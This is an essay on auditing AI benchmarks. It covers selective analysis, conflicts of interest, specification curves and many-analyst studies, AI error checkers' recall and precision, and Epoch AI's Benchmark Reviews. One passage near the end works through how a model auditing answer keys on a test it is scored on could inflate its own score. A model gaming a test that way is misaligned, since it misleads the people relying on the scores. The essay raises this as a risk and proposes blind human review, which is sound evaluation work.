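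METR had maintainers review 47 human-written patches along with the AI-written ones. Without the human patches, METR would have blamed the AI systems for rejections caused by the maintainers' general strictness. It also paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality, which seems a better incentive than paying per review.

### How audits go wrong

An auditor who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can publish a misleading correction, even if they can defend every choice in good faith. For example, five choices with two defensible options each produce 32 versions of the headline figure. If those versions have a standard deviation of 10%, the highest will typically be about 20% above the average.

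When reviewers disagree, the result similarly depends on the rule for resolving disagreements, as the competing error rates for Humanity's Last Exam showed. An auditor who chooses that rule after seeing the reviews is in effect choosing the result. Raw agreement can also be misleading. If two reviewers each mark a random 10% of items as faulty without reading them, they will agree on 82% of items, mostly because both call most items fine. At that rate of flagging, 90% agreement is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

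It's also easy to correct only the errors that hurt a favoured system. Suppose two systems both score 70%, and the grader has wrongly failed each of them on 3% of the tasks. If one developer checks its own system's failures and gets those marks corrected, its system leads by 73% to 70%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people look for bugs when a result disappoints them. The remedy is to apply every correction to every system. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026, models did significantly better. Epoch re-ran the key models, and its default chart shows only the results from the new version.

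Auditors may also gain from what they find. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro by Datacurve, which has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, and that both rates were near zero for DeepSWE. If correct solutions fail 24% of the time, a perfect system would score only 76%, which is below the current top score. Unless copying explains the higher score, the 24% rate probably doesn't hold for the whole benchmark.

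OpenAI had a stake in the same benchmark. When it withdrew its endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro, its agent Codex had scored 31 on that test, compared with 64 to 84 on others. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that Codex, running GPT-5.5, then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. OpenAI's stake is a reason to check its findings, and the independent audit of SWE-Bench Pro found broadly similar problems.

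In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl worries about auditors that AI developers hire, and compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating could go to a competitor. The penalties for bad work can also be tiny. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. The comparison fits safety certificates better than audits of public benchmarks, because anyone can look at the disputed items in a public benchmark. It applies fully to audits that rely on confidential evidence.

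### Many analyses of the same data

A specification curve guards against selective analysis. The analyst lists the defensible options for each analytic choice, runs every combination, and plots the results in order of size. A grid underneath shows which choices produced each result.

METR's January announcement contains enough data for a very small audit. Two task suites and three starting years give six doubling times, from 89 to 197 days. Time horizons double within seven months in all six versions, so the claim of rapid growth doesn't depend on the choice of suite or starting year. A claim that they double within four months holds in only two. This doesn't give the claim a one-in-three probability, because the six versions share most of their data, and adding more starting years after 2023 would raise the proportion without adding evidence.

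One analyst may still overlook options that others would consider. In a many-analyst study, separate teams get the same data and question, and each chooses its own method. The best-known example, from psychology, is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), in which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect.

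If only one of those teams had done the work, readers would have seen one estimate with one confidence interval, and no sign that another team might have reached the opposite conclusion. Social scientists now study this problem on a larger scale. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, which examines whether published findings are robust, reproducible and replicable.

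The reanalyses of METR's data resemble a many-analyst study, but the analysts chose themselves and asked different questions. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and an analyst who finds nothing wrong may not publish. It would be more informative to recruit a dozen teams, have them all estimate the same quantity, such as the doubling time since 2024, and publish every answer.

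### AI systems as auditors

Much of this work is slow for people, so it is useful to know how well AI can do it. We can measure a checker by its recall, the share of real errors it finds, and its precision, the share of its reported errors that are real.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the recall of AI checkers on economics papers that evaluate public policies. They wanted to check 1,000 papers written by AI. They first classified the kinds of errors found in research, then tested how often each checker caught them. In February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

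The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper contains several, as real papers may well do. Codex 5.6 Sol is also the best of 80 configurations, so some of its lead could be luck. The precision results come from a different model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott selected it. A checker can improve its recall by flagging more passages, so recall and precision need to be measured on the same model.

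Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on how many items are faulty. Suppose a checker catches 99% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 300 faulty, it raises 297 correct flags and 35 false ones, for a precision of 89%. If only 20 items are faulty, it raises about 20 correct flags and 49 false ones, and precision drops to 29%.

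Other studies do report precision. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83%), but these people were the study's own authors, judging their own tool. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports 84% precision for a method that looks for questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model assess them. This method is good at finding questions whose scoring marks correct answers as wrong, but it's unlikely to find questions whose scoring is too lenient.

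Studies often measure recall by planting errors, and their scoring rules can bias the results. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document. If a checker found a real error that hadn't been planted, it was scored as a false positive, which makes precision look too low. The study also counted a planted error as found whenever a checker named the right line, even if the checker described the wrong problem, which could make recall look too high.

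Results on other material are much worse than 99%. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published theory papers that he knew contained errors, and none located a true error without substantial human guidance. In tests with older models, Brodeur and co-authors found that AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of results, and that people with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than people without it. The prompt matters too. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that explicitly asking two models to verify a manuscript raised their detection rate from 12% to 22%. An auditor should therefore test the chosen model and prompt on items like those under audit.

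AI has made far more audits worth doing. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott estimate that the lowest cost of reaching 50% recall fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. An auditor could run an AI checker on every item and have people review the flagged ones. People would also need to review a random sample of the rest, because the checkers' confidence scores aren't reliable enough to show which items don't need human review.

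A model that audits a test on which it is also scored can inflate its own score. Suppose 5 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys, and a model answers 95 questions correctly, including the 5 with wrong keys. It disagrees with the key on 10 questions, 5 because it is wrong and 5 because the key is, so it scores 90%. If the same model then audits the keys and trusts its own answers, it will flag all 10, and its score will rise to 100% instead of the correct 95%. Using another company's model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. A better safeguard is to show human experts both answers without telling them which one came from the key.

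OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro ran this risk, since the company's own Codex agents investigated the tasks. But the human engineers judged more tasks faulty than the agents did, so there's little sign that the agents overstated the benchmark's faults.

### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

In October 2026, Epoch AI announced Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to be one consistent source on the quality of AI benchmarks. Its ratings are "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". The third is useful because people otherwise tend to assume that a benchmark is sound if nobody has complained about it.

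In one of the first results, Epoch AI rates SWE-bench Verified as flawed, reversing its earlier judgement. It had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, or 25 to 50 tasks, well below the 82 that OpenAI found.

Whether a benchmark is good enough depends on the claim it is used to support, so a single rating can't settle the question. Faults in a sixth of the tasks are enough to make a one-point lead meaningless, but they can't explain why one model scores 75% and another 20%. Leaked answers could explain a gap that large. A rating of "flawed" should therefore mean different things to someone choosing between two leading models and someone checking whether AI has improved since 2024.

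Epoch AI also develops benchmarks, so it has a stake in how people rate them. Its correction of FrontierMath is a good sign, since it published an embarrassing error rate for its own work. But a rating of FrontierMath would be more credible coming from someone else.
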